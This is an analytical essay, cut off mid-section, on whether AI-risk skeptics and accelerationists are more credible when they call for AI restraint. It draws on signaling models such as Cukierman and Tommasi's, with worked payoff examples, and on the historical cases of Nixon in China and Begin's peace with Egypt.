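# Are skeptics of AI risk more credible when they call for restraint?

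## What does it mean for a promise of AI restraint to be credible?

In February 1972 Richard Nixon became the first American president to visit the People's Republic of China, and he met Mao Zedong, the chairman of the Chinese Communist Party, in Beijing. The two governments had gone 23 years without official diplomatic ties. Nixon had made his name fighting communism. As a young congressman on the House Un-American Activities Committee, he led the pursuit of Alger Hiss, an alleged Soviet spy. That record helped protect him at home from the charge of going soft on a communist rival. Mike Mansfield, who led the Democrats in the Senate, said in a December 1971 interview that perhaps only a Nixon could have done it and "gotten away with it". "Only Nixon could go to China" has since become a saying about any policy that its natural opponent is best placed to carry out, whether or not the visit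 itself supports the idea.

Many of those who want governments to limit AI have warned for years that it could cause a catastrophe, so listeners expect them to call for limits. If the call came instead from someone who had always dismissed the danger, wanted AI built as fast as possible, or saw China as an enemy to outrun, would American voters find it easier to believe that the limit was necessary? Would the Chinese government find it easier to believe that the Americans meant it? The answers could well differ, and much of the confusion about this subject comes from treating the two questions as one.

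### What counts as restraint

Restraint means any limit that a government or company accepts on building, releasing or using AI. The sacrifice involved ranges from very small to enormous.

Testing before release is one of the smaller sacrifices an AI developer can promise. Evaluators search a new model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. This delays the release by some weeks, but if the model passes, the developer sells it as planned. *The Hugging Face Incident* describes a bill from the US representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would place a similar burden on developers. They would publish safety cases (written arguments that a system is safe), report critical incidents and submit to audits.

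A government gives up more when it promises human control over weapons, meaning that a person will always decide whether to fire. Its armed forces would react somewhat more slowly, which could matter a great deal against an enemy that cheats. Cheating is hard to spot because a missile battery looks the same from outside whether or not an officer has to approve the launch.

A halt in development requires the greatest sacrifice. Developers stop training more capable systems for a fixed period or until they meet some condition. They forgo revenue, the public waits longer for any benefits the systems would have provided, and any rival who carries on gains the lead that the others gave up. The greater the sacrifice, the more reason an audience has to wonder why anyone would propose the limit sincerely or keep to it.

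### Three things that "credible" can mean

A proposal is *credible advice* if it convinces its audience that the facts call for the policy. An offer shows *credible intent* if it convinces a rival that its maker intends to carry it out. A promise is a *lasting commitment* if people expect it to survive changes in leadership, interests and circumstances.

Suppose an American president has spent years calling AI catastrophe a fantasy. After a secret briefing, the president goes on television and asks for a halt to training the most capable models, provided that China halts too. Many voters will find this advice credible, reasoning that something in the briefing must have been alarming because the president had no wish to find it so.

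Officials in Beijing may draw the same conclusion about the briefing and still not trust the offer. A president who has just learned how powerful these systems are has a new motive to want them, and to want China to stop while American work continues in secret. So the discovery that makes the advice believable can also make the president's intent look worse. Even if Beijing decides that the president is sincere, the halt may rest on an executive order that the next president can quickly revoke. The president's past skepticism doesn't make the intent or the commitment credible, even if the advice is.

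The gap also appears in practice. In November 2026 a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which attacked the AI company Anthropic ahead of its sale of shares to the public. Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control. The signatories do not dispute this, but they charge that the company "races to build it first" and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". These complaints are about intent and lasting commitment. Even if the charges are unfair, more warnings from Anthropic, however well argued, would not answer them.

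### Cheap talk, costly signals and changing one's mind

Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* when the speaker loses nothing by sending it and remains free to act otherwise. Most public statements about AI restraint are cheap talk. Such messages can still be informative. Two drivers meeting at a narrow bridge can believe each other's hand signals because neither wants a collision. Cheap talk stops being informative when a liar would benefit from saying the same thing, and a state that secretly plans to go on training has good reason to announce a halt if the announcement slows its rival down.

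A *costly signal* is an act that shows intent because someone insincere would lose too much by doing it. Some signals require an immediate sacrifice, as when a government admits foreign inspectors to its data centers. Others hurt a government only if it breaks its word, as when it writes the promise into a law with penalties or makes it so publicly that voters would punish a retreat. The strength of a signal depends less on the size of the loss than on how much more an insincere party would lose than a sincere one. If both would be equally willing to act, the act doesn't help an observer tell them apart. For example, a lab that really intends to stop training loses little by dismantling the computers it would have used, but a lab that intends to cheat loses the means to keep training.

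A speaker's reputation can affect how much they risk by making a particular statement. A *dove*, a leader known for preferring compromise with a rival state, pleases supporters by offering talks, while a *hawk*, a leader known for preferring confrontation, may anger their own supporters by doing the same.

Listeners start with a *prior belief*, their estimate of how likely a claim is to be true before anyone speaks. They then compare how likely the speaker would be to send this message if the claim were true with how likely if it were false. Their belief should change little if the speaker would have sent the message either way, but a lot if the speaker would hardly ever send it unless the claim were true.

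Suppose officials believe that 10 of every 100 new AI models are dangerous, and they can hire either of two testing firms. The jumpy firm flags all 10 dangerous models and 80 of the 90 harmless ones. When it flags a model, the chance that the model is dangerous is 10 in 90, or about 11 percent, barely above the original 10 percent. The sparing firm flags only 5 of the dangerous models, but also only 1 of the harmless ones. When it flags a model, the chance that the model is dangerous is 5 in 6, or about 83 percent.

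The sparing firm's warnings are valuable, but its reassurances are not, because it lets 5 dangerous models through. When it stays silent, the officials' estimate of the danger falls only from 10 percent to about 5. The jumpy firm's warnings are weak evidence, but any model it passes is certainly safe. By the same reasoning, anyone who treats skeptics' warnings as better evidence of AI danger should accept that their reassurances are poor evidence of AI safety. The economists Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi used similar reasoning in a formal model of politicians in 1998.

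Listeners also have to consider motives, and in 2026 the motives of AI companies are in dispute. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, observe that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk now support calls to slow AI down, perhaps for self-serving reasons, but add that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, collects the cynical explanations for such warnings: they advertise how powerful the product is, distract from harms that are already happening, or invite rules that only the largest companies can satisfy. If any of these is true, a company has a reason to issue the warning even if the warning is false, so the warning is weaker evidence of danger.

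Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who thinks the danger is high, replies that the company leaders said the same things before they had companies, and that researchers with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. These points are a good reply to the charge that the leaders are making up the danger, but they do much less to show that the leaders would stop even if they could continue, which is what a rival company or government needs to know.

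### Skeptics, accelerationists and hawks

Three kinds of people could act against type by proposing a policy that their known leaning would have led them to oppose. A *skeptic of AI risk* believes that catastrophic harm from AI is unlikely or exaggerated. An *accelerationist* wants faster development and fewer rules, whatever they believe about the danger. A *hawk* favors a hard line towards a rival state. Commentators often conflate the three, partly because one argument does link them. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that a country should remove any safeguard that slows it down, because China (or, seen from Beijing, the United States) might come to dominate AI. A hawk who accepts this argument ends up supporting an accelerationist's program. Abiri thinks the argument is mistaken and that the security problem calls for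 stronger rules.

The psychologist Steven Pinker is a skeptic. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) recalls that in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* he already doubted stories of AI exterminating humanity, and he ridicules a more recent one. But he is not an accelerationist. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a mock adjudication of Pinker's quarrel with Alexander, Robbins (2026) finds that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. Pinker also signed the statement against Anthropic.

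Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the company Extropic, better known online as Beff Jezos, also signed the statement. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, identifies him with e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement for advancing technology as fast as possible. The statement condemns Anthropic for racing, which is an odd complaint for an accelerationist to endorse, but it also accuses the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and that may be the part that appealed to him. Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute has warned about superintelligence for many years, signed too, so the signatures don't show that the signatories agree about risk. As a political force, accelerationists mostly oppose regulation, as one would expect. Leicht, in *Failing the Future*, describes their operatives trying to win large exemptions from regulation and to kill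 state bills that are even slightly concerned with safety.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is a China hawk but plainly not an accelerationist. In January 2025 he introduced a bill to cut off American AI research and trade in AI technology with China. That September, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced another, which would make developers of advanced AI submit their systems to a federal evaluation program before deploying them. Some critics of AI safety rules want speed but are not hawks on the most important trade question. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarizes Alexander's complaint that such critics invoke competition with China and then support selling China advanced chips.

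Political scientists who study peacemaking have emphasized the advantages of hawks, and Goldfien (2025) points out in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that they have concentrated on leaders who answer to voters. None of this research is directly about people who doubt a technology's dangers.

### What the skeptics believe

The best-known case for skepticism is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean like electricity or the internet, which brought great changes over decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products, and both from adoption, when people rearrange their work around the products. Adoption is slow. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.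 Electric dynamos made little difference to productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their factories.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same slowness to protect people from catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, because an organization will watch a system handle trivial decisions before giving it important ones. A robot that breaks traffic laws to fetch paperclips sooner will never be put in charge of a factory. They don't claim to have shown that the risk is zero. They call it "speculative", meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle the matter. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of striking the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved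 the question. By contrast, more observation will not remove most of the uncertainty in a forecast of nuclear war. If they are right that the risk from AI is speculative in this sense, evidence ought to be able to raise a skeptic's low prior estimate of it.

Their policy follows from the uncertainty. Drastic measures against superintelligence would do serious damage if AI turned out to be normal, and they would take useful tools away from people defending computer networks. Their essay does not cover military AI, so it offers no guidance on a promise about weapons.

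They returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They accept that people will misuse AI and that slow adoption offers no protection, since attackers don't have to reform an organization before using it. But they oppose licensing and any attempt to keep powerful models out of circulation. They argue that determined adversaries catch up within months, so governments would have to keep adding restrictions for very little gain. They would rather put the effort into resilience, such as by helping hospitals and power grids find their own security flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

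The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds at length, disputing six of their theses, including slow adoption and the existence of strict speed limits on progress. Some skeptics also make concessions. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, broadly counts himself a skeptic, yet he reports that in a 2022 tournament a group of proven forecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that AI achieved one in July 2025. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by working with the company's model Claude. These are advances in methods, so an argument about adoption can still hold. But Williams thinks that the strongest skeptical arguments challenge only the speed and scale of the change, not its direction, and that skeptics have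 to act on the possibility that they are wrong.

Skeptics of this kind oppose some forms of restraint more than others, so their support for some forms would be less surprising. Kapoor and Narayanan already regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention that, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. If they endorsed it, a listener who knew their work would learn almost nothing about the danger. But O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that AI safety does not require "any extraordinary steps like pausing AI". If he came to support a pause, the same listener would have good reason to ask what new evidence he had seen.

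## Why would a policy be more believable when its natural opponent proposes it?

In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert worked out how a rational decision maker, such as a president, would use imperfect advice. He found that it can make sense to consult an adviser who shares the decision maker's leaning rather than a neutral one. Like the sparing testing firm described earlier, such an adviser is useful on the rare occasions when they recommend the opposite of what the decision maker meant to do.

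For example, suppose a president lets companies release their AI models unless the chance of serious danger is above 50 percent, and 10 of every 100 models are dangerous. A neutral adviser warns against 8 of the 10 dangerous models and 18 of the 90 harmless ones, so after a warning the chance of danger is 8 in 26, or about 31 percent, and the president still allows the release. An adviser who leans towards release warns against only 4 of the dangerous models and 2 of the harmless ones. But after one of these warnings the chance of danger is 4 in 6, or about 67 percent, so the president blocks the release.

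The biased adviser is most useful to people who are hard to alarm. A president who was more worried to begin with, and would block a release over a 15 percent chance of danger, would act on the neutral adviser's warnings too. That president would choose the neutral adviser, because heeding those warnings would stop 8 dangerous models instead of 4.

Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser warns a leader of the harm a policy could do before anyone carries the policy out. Myers thinks this warning is especially valuable to leaders who will have to answer for their mistakes.

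### A leader who knows and voters who don't

Calvert assumed that his advisers were biased. Politicians are more complicated because they want particular policies but also consider how voters will react when they choose what to propose. In *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) tried to explain why populist parties sometimes carry out free-market reforms and why hawks sometimes make peace. They concluded that a policy's credibility depends on the combination of policy and politician, so the same proposal can convince voters when it comes from one leader but not from another.

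The algebra below comes from Cukierman and Tommasi's 1995 working paper of the same title, which contains a version of the argument simple enough to check by hand. They applied it to market reform and to trading land for peace, but applying it to AI only requires changing the labels.

A simple model places AI policies on a line, with the existing rules at 0, restraint at x and fewer rules at −x. A leader can propose restraint, fewer rules or nothing. Voters decide on any proposal in a referendum, and the existing rules stay if they reject it. Cukierman and Tommasi point out that leaders in many countries need the approval of powerful interest groups, which can show disapproval in ways ranging from binding referendums to assassination. These groups can take the place of the voters, so the model can still apply even though few countries would settle AI policy by referendum.

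The best policy depends on which of three states the world is in. In state a, AI poses a severe danger and everyone has more reason to want restraint. In state 0, conditions are ordinary and the existing rules suit the typical voter. In state −a, AI is so safe and useful that the typical voter would be better off with fewer rules. States a and −a each have probability p, and state 0 has probability 1 − 2p. Everyone knows these probabilities, but only the leader learns the true state.

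Cukierman and Tommasi think it natural that leaders know more than voters. Leaders have specialists and intelligence services, while most citizens have little reason to study the effects of every policy. Goldfien points out that the argument fails without this gap in knowledge. Some dictators answer to officials who are experienced in foreign affairs and may even be the dictator's own source of information, so a hawkish dictator has no special power to convince them. Similarly, a researcher who has tested a dangerous model herself would learn little from a president's sudden alarm about it.

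The outcome of the vote depends on the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other. If z is the policy that results and s is the state, the median voter's payoff is −|z − s|, and the payoff of a leader who leans towards speed is −|z − (s − c)|. Each of them loses by the distance between the policy they get and the policy they want. The number c measures how far the leader leans, and voters know it. Severe danger moves the leader and the voter towards restraint by the same amount, but the leader still wants less restraint than the voter, by c.

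Cukierman and Tommasi then impose three conditions:

- a − c is greater than x/2. In severe danger the leader's ideal policy is a − c, and this condition puts it closer to restraint than to the existing rules. The danger is great enough to overcome the leader's leaning.
- c is greater than x/2. In ordinary conditions the leader's ideal policy is −c, which is closer to fewer rules than to the existing ones. The leaning is strong enough that the leader would push for speed even without a good reason.
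- p is less than 1/3. This makes ordinary conditions more likely than severe danger, and also more likely than the very safe state.

When all three conditions hold, the leader proposes restraint if the danger is severe and fewer rules otherwise. Voters accept restraint and reject fewer rules. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own behavior, and that voters draw the correct conclusions from what the leader does.

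### A worked example

Let x = 1, c = 0.6, a = 1.2 and p = 0.2. Then a − c and c are both 0.6, which is above x/2 = 0.5, and p is below 1/3, so the conditions hold. The distances determine the payoffs.

| State and probability | Payoff to | Restraint | Existing rules | Fewer rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe danger, 0.2 | Leader | −0.4 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| | Median voter | −0.2 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Ordinary conditions, 0.6 | Leader | −1.6 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
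| | Median voter | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Very safe, 0.2 | Leader | −2.8 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| | Median voter | −2.2 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

In severe danger, the leader proposes restraint, voters accept it, and the leader's payoff is −0.4. Any other choice would leave the existing rules in place and give the leader −0.6. In ordinary conditions, the leader proposes fewer rules, voters reject the proposal, and the leader gets −0.6. Staying silent would also give −0.6, while proposing restraint would give −1.6 because voters would accept it. In the very safe state, a false call for restraint would likewise lower the leader's payoff, from −1.8 to −2.8.

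This leader proposes restraint only when the danger is severe, so a voter who hears the proposal knows the danger is severe. Accepting gives the voter −0.2 and rejecting gives −1.2, so the voter accepts.

A proposal for fewer rules is much less informative. The leader makes it both in the very safe state, which has probability 0.2, and in ordinary conditions, which have probability 0.6. Given the proposal, the chance that fewer rules are a good idea is therefore 0.2 in 0.8, or 25 percent. Accepting gives the voter −0.8 on average and rejecting gives −0.3, so the voter rejects.

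Cukierman and Tommasi argue that the leader would still propose fewer rules in ordinary conditions, despite expecting voters to reject the proposal. Making it can't leave the leader worse off than saying nothing, and would leave the leader better off if voters happened to accept it.

A leader who leans equally far towards restraint instead has an ideal policy of s + 0.6. In ordinary conditions, this leader prefers restraint (−0.4) to the existing rules (−0.6), and so proposes it then as well as when the danger is severe. A voter can conclude from the proposal only that the state is not the very safe one. This raises the chance of severe danger from 20 percent to p/(1 − p), or 25 percent, which is still too low, so the voter rejects restraint.

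The voter also rejects it when the danger is real. In that case the leader is telling the truth and has the better policy, but the voter gets −1.2 instead of −0.2. Cukierman and Tommasi liken this problem to crying wolf, but their leader doesn't need a record of false alarms. It's enough for voters to know that the leader would have raised the alarm even if there were no danger.

The restraint-leaning leader can't make a call for restraint credible by promising to keep quiet in ordinary conditions, because voters have no reason to believe the promise. If they did believe it, they would accept any call for restraint, and the leader could then get −0.4 instead of −0.6 by making the call in ordinary conditions.

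The median voter does equally well under either leader, with an average payoff of −0.28 across the three states. The speed-leaning leader can deliver restraint when it's needed but can't deliver fewer rules when they are needed, and the restraint-leaning leader has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The model therefore supports only a comparison between messengers for a particular policy. Someone who already knows that AI is dangerous would prefer the speed-leaning messenger for restraint.

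### When the messenger stops mattering

If p is 0.4 and the other numbers stay the same, voters now think severe danger (0.4) is twice as likely as ordinary conditions (0.2) before anyone proposes anything. When the restraint-leaning leader calls for restraint, voters raise their estimate of the chance of severe danger to 0.4/0.6, or about 67 percent. The voter's expected payoff is about −0.47 from accepting and −0.8 from rejecting, so the voter accepts.

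A call for restraint from a leader who favors speed would still be better evidence, since it would raise the chance to 100 percent. But it wouldn't change the vote, because voters who are already alarmed will accept restraint from anyone.

The dividing line is at 1/3 because the voter has equal amounts to gain and lose. By accepting restraint, the voter gains x if the danger is severe and loses x if conditions are ordinary, so the chance of severe danger must be better than even. Even a leader who leans towards restraint wouldn't propose it in the very safe state, so after that leader's proposal the chance of severe danger is p/(1 − p), which passes one half when p passes 1/3. In practice, polls can help show whether a real electorate thinks severe danger is less likely than ordinary conditions. If it doesn't, there is no need to look for a skeptic to propose restraint.

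The strength of the leader's leaning matters too. With x = 1 and a = 1.2, the first two conditions hold only if c is between 0.5 and 0.7. A leader with a leaning of 0.4 in either direction would leave the existing rules alone in ordinary conditions, so voters could believe a call for restraint from either leader.

A leader with a leaning of 0.8 towards speed has the opposite problem. Even in severe danger, this leader would rather keep the existing rules than accept restraint. A call for restraint from such a person would rightly astonish voters, but they would never hear one. Greater danger would lead a wider range of leaders to call for restraint. If a were 3 instead of 1.2, a leader with any leaning up to 2.5 would do so. The best messenger is therefore someone who would be moved by a real emergency but not by ordinary news, rather than the most extreme accelerationist.

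The strength of the leaning also determines what voters can learn from a proposal for fewer rules. The leader with a leaning of 0.6 always proposes restraint in severe danger, so if this leader proposes fewer rules, voters can conclude that there is no severe danger. They learn nothing from the same proposal by a leader with a leaning of 1.8, who would want fewer rules even in severe danger. An accelerationist's reassurance is therefore informative only to an audience that is confident the accelerationist would not have given it if the danger were severe.

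### Elections and extreme policies

In practice voters don't know exactly how far a leader leans. A party's position shifts as its factions gain and lose influence, and outsiders can't easily tell such a shift from a response to new facts. Cukierman and Tommasi include this uncertainty in their main model, where the vote is an election instead of a referendum. The model's two parties are left and right, but they could equally be a speed party and a restraint party.

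Suppose the speed party is in office and learns how dangerous AI is. The danger can now take any value on a bell curve, rather than one of three values. The party's ideal policy is the sum of the danger, its known leaning and a hidden component from its internal politics. It commits to a platform, and voters then choose between the two parties. If the restraint party wins, it learns the danger for itself and carries out its own ideal policy. Both parties care about policy when in office and also enjoy office for its own sake.

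If the speed party moves its platform towards restraint, it gains votes by being nearer the center. Cukierman and Tommasi call this the Hotelling effect. But voters also raise their estimate of the danger, since the danger may be why the party moved, and this gives them more reason to vote for the restraint party. This is the expectation effect.

The Hotelling effect is stronger if the hidden component varies more than the danger does. In equilibrium, a party moves its platform only half as far as its ideal policy has moved, so when the speed party's platform moves 1 towards restraint, a voter infers that the party's ideal has moved by 2. If the danger accounts for a quarter of the total variance, the voter attributes a quarter of the inferred shift, or 0.5, to the danger. The voter's own ideal policy then moves 0.5 towards restraint, which leaves the party 0.5 closer to the voter than before.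 If the danger accounts for three quarters of the variance, the voter's ideal moves by 1.5, and the party ends up 0.5 further away.

This variance condition serves the same purpose as the requirement that p be below 1/3. In both versions, voters must have good reason to suspect that a proposal reflects the politician's leaning rather than the facts. If they took every proposal at face value, any politician could propose any policy and be believed.

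When the condition holds, the party one would expect tends to carry out moderate policies, and the other party tends to carry out extreme ones. The chance that a party carries out a policy is the chance that it proposes the policy multiplied by the chance that it then wins. The restraint party proposes restraint more often, but it gets fewer votes as its proposals become more severe, because voters attribute most of the severity to the party's internal politics. The speed party rarely proposes severe restraint, but has a good chance of winning when it does. The restraint party is therefore more likely to carry out moderate restraint, because it proposes it more often, while the speed party is more likely to carry out severe restraint, because it has a better chance of winning with it. If the proposed restraint is extreme enough, the restraint party has no chance of winning, and only the speed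 party can carry out the policy.

If this applies to AI, testing before release should usually come from politicians who have always favored it. A halt in development, if one ever came, would more likely come from politicians who had opposed the idea. A halt would also be rare, because the extreme conditions that call for one are rare.

Cukierman and Tommasi find that such reversals are more likely when the median voter's position is less uncertain, when the parties' known positions are closer together, and when the parties care more about holding office. So if the speed party and the restraint party became bitterly polarized over AI, the speed party would become less likely to reverse itself and propose restraint, even though a reversal would be more dramatic.

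AI may not meet the variance condition. Its abilities have changed so fast that forecasters with good records have misjudged them, and voters may reasonably think that the danger is changing more than any party's internal politics. If they do, a speed party that embraced restraint would convince voters that AI was dangerous, but many of them would then vote for the party that had been warning about it all along. A speed party that foresaw this would have a reason not to call for restraint.

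### Competing explanations

Cowen and Sutter (1998) propose a different model in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*. They distinguish issues that depend on information, where everyone could in principle agree on the right policy, from issues that depend on values, where agreement is impossible. In their model, politicians know which sort of issue they are facing, but voters don't. When a right-wing president adopts a left-wing policy, voters can infer that the issue depends on information and that the information favors the policy.

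Cowen returned to the distinction in *Candidate selection in an “only Nixon can go to China” world* (2013), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. Many American hawks could come to believe that an opening to China would help defeat communism, because that was a question of knowledge. But he suspects that nothing could persuade the elderly that they would benefit from moving money from Medicare, which pays for their health care, to preschool programs. He also concludes, mischievously, that party activists should hesitate before supporting ideologues of their own, because those politicians are best able to betray them.

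Restraint on AI involves both questions of fact and conflicts of interest. Whether AI could escape human control is a question of fact, and a converted accelerationist might help settle it for voters. But a worker whose job is at risk and an investor in data centers could agree on every fact about AI and still want different rules, and an unexpected advocate wouldn't do much to bring them together.

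Cowen and Sutter's result also requires citizens to vote retrospectively, judging politicians by how their policies turned out, whereas Cukierman and Tommasi's voters decide before they see the outcome. Cukierman and Tommasi's assumption seems to fit a halt in AI development better. If a halt prevented a catastrophe, voters would see nothing happen, just as they would if there had never been any danger, so they would find it hard to reward the president for it.

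A critic writing on the economics website Econlib gives a less flattering explanation of why unlikely politicians succeed. If the party that tends to favor a foolish policy proposes it, the other party objects loudly and the proposal fails. The policy has a better chance if the other party proposes it, because the people who would have objected are then in charge of it and nobody is left to fight it. On this account, the policy's success is no evidence that it's a good one.

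If an accelerationist president imposed a halt and accelerationists in Congress kept quiet, they might have learned of the danger, or they might just be loyal, so the political victory alone would be weak evidence of danger. Cukierman and Tommasi's model can't distinguish these cases because it has no opposition that could choose to speak or keep silent. An observer could get some evidence by checking whether accelerationists who owe the president nothing also changed their minds.

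Later models reach similar conclusions by different reasoning. In *Policy Reversal* (*American Economic Review*, 2010), Moen and Riis confirm that reversals can occur in equilibrium when a government's choice of policy reveals something about both its preferences and the circumstances. One reason is that a party in office has better opportunities to reveal information than its challenger. The other is that a left-wing government's reputation protects it when it advertises a right-wing policy. If they are right, an accelerationist in office should be a more effective advocate of restraint than one who only writes about it.

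The model in Martinelli and Matsui's *Policy Reversals and Electoral Competition with Privately Informed Parties* (2002) doesn't depend on the advantage of office. Both parties know which policies would be good for voters, and voters try to infer this from the positions the parties announce. Whenever the announcements reveal the truth, the left-wing party's policies in power are to the right of the right-wing party's policies in power. This is because the left-wing party moves right to be sure of winning when right-wing policies become more attractive, while the right-wing party keeps its radical position. This result is stronger than Cukierman and Tommasi's, in which only extreme policies come from the unexpected party.

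Changing position can also damage a politician's reputation. In Andreottola's model in *Flip-flopping and Electoral Concerns*, a change of position suggests to voters that the politician was poorly informed, so politicians who care about reelection may stick with a bad policy to avoid the stigma. The leader in Cukierman and Tommasi's referendum doesn't face this problem, because the leader's leaning is a matter of taste and nobody has to admit to a mistake. An accelerationist who always said that AI might be dangerous but wanted it anyway could likewise call for restraint without admitting to a mistake, but someone who has spent years assuring the public that the danger is imaginary could not.

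### What the model leaves out

Cukierman and Tommasi offer an explanation of why a leader's advice can be credible. Voters in their model know the leader will carry out the policy because proposals are binding. A proposal that wins the referendum becomes policy, and an incumbent who wins reelection keeps to the platform. Cukierman and Tommasi state that these announcements are not cheap talk.

The argument depends heavily on this assumption. In ordinary conditions, the speed-leaning leader in the worked example avoids making a false call for restraint because voters would accept it, leaving the leader with −1.6 instead of −0.6. If the leader could instead win the vote, gain a reputation for statesmanship and then let companies carry on as before, the leader would lose nothing by making the false call, and voters could no longer treat it as proof of severe danger. So a speech in favor of a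 halt, even from a lifelong accelerationist, is much weaker evidence than a law that the speaker would find hard to escape.

The model also contains no foreign rival. In Cukierman and Tommasi's referendum, the value of restraint depends only on the state of the world, not on what other countries do. *The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) does model two states that distrust each other. In the worked example, restraint raises the median voter's payoff in severe danger from −1.2 to −0.2, a gain of 1. Suppose the voter would lose 2 if China kept developing AI while the United States stopped. Even a voter who was certain of the danger would then reject restraint unless the chance of China continuing was below one half.

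## What do past leaders who acted against type show?

Nixon's opening to China gave the argument its name, but Menachem Begin's peace with Egypt and Ronald Reagan's missile treaty with the Soviet Union fit it better. In all three cases a foreign rival also had to agree, so each case bears on what convinced the rival as well as what convinced voters.

### Nixon and Mao

In Cukierman and Tommasi's model, a leader learns something in office that outweighs their known leaning. Nixon seems to have changed his mind before he took office. In 1967, the year before his election, he argued in *Foreign Affairs* against leaving China outside the family of nations forever. According to a State Department summary of the official documents, he took office determined to improve relations. Within days he ordered officials to encourage speculation that he wanted a rapprochement with China.

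China's quarrel with the Soviet Union had created the opportunity. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, and according to a memorandum held by the Ford Library, fear of a Russian invasion was a major motive for China's new openness. The quarrel was public knowledge, so Americans didn't need a hawk to tell them about it.

Nixon prepared the visit in secret, sending Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, to Beijing in July 1971 before announcing on television that he would go himself. The trip needed no vote in Congress. John Ashbrook, a conservative congressman from Ohio, ran against Nixon for the 1972 Republican nomination, partly in protest, and won no primaries. Nixon's record may have helped him more by leaving his natural critics without a leader than by informing voters, much as the critic on Econlib would expect.

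The best evidence of what the Chinese wanted is the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation between Chairman Mao Zedong and President Richard Nixon* (1972). Mao joked that he had voted for Nixon. "I like rightists," he said, adding that he was "comparatively happy" when people on the right came to power. Nixon replied that in America, at least for the moment, "those on the right can do what those on the left talk about". Goldfien attributes Nixon's reply to Mao. If Mao had said it, it would be good evidence that rivals value a hawk's standing at home, but Nixon said it as a sales pitch.

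Kissinger then suggested that rightists were also preferable because the American left was pro-Soviet and would oppose a move towards China. Mao replied, "Exactly that." He had already remarked that if the Democrats returned to office, China would have to deal with them. The two countries established full diplomatic relations in 1979 under Jimmy Carter, a Democrat whom Goldfien considers a dove.

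### Begin and Sadat

Menachem Begin, who became Israel's prime minister in 1977, had once led the Irgun, an underground armed group. *Time* magazine called him a "superhawk", and Cukierman and Tommasi point out that he had spent ten years vehemently opposing trading land for peace. Yet he gave Egypt back the whole Sinai peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967.

Egypt's offer had changed. Anwar Sadat, its president since 1970, had launched a surprise attack on Israel in 1973. In September 1977 he sent his deputy prime minister to Morocco for a secret meeting with Moshe Dayan of Begin's government, and in November he flew to Jerusalem and addressed the Israeli parliament. Sadat and Begin reached the Camp David accords in 1978 and then a peace treaty. Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers from Sinai, and Egypt normalized relations and opened the Suez Canal to Israeli ships.

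Many Israelis apparently drew the conclusion the model predicts. Goldfien quotes the political scientist Yaacov Bar-Siman-Tov, who wrote that the public found Begin's concessions reasonable because a man with his beliefs would have made them only if there were no other choice. Just before parliament voted on the accords, 75 percent of Israelis supported them.

Some of that support must have been due to Sadat. Israelis had expected Arab leaders to be unwilling to make peace, and his visit to Jerusalem was a credible sign that he was willing, because it exposed him to the fury of other Arab governments. A dovish Israeli prime minister would have benefited from the visit too. Begin also gave up less of what he cared about than the size of Sinai suggests. Sadat was willing to make a separate peace that played down Palestinian national aspirations, so Begin didn't have to compromise on what he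 considered non-negotiable.

Sadat does seem to have valued Begin's reputation. Kissinger recalled that Sadat thought a strong Israeli leader would make peace, not an affable one. That recollection may have been shaped partly by knowing that Sadat and Begin did make peace. But in 1975, two years before Begin's election, Sadat was already complaining to the American ambassador that Israel lacked a leader who could guide the public.

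Sadat had no election to fear at home. Security men broke up student protests against his trip, and when his foreign ministers resigned, he acted as his own foreign minister. But in 1981 Islamist soldiers assassinated him, and the peace with Israel was one of their grievances.

### Reagan's path to the INF treaty

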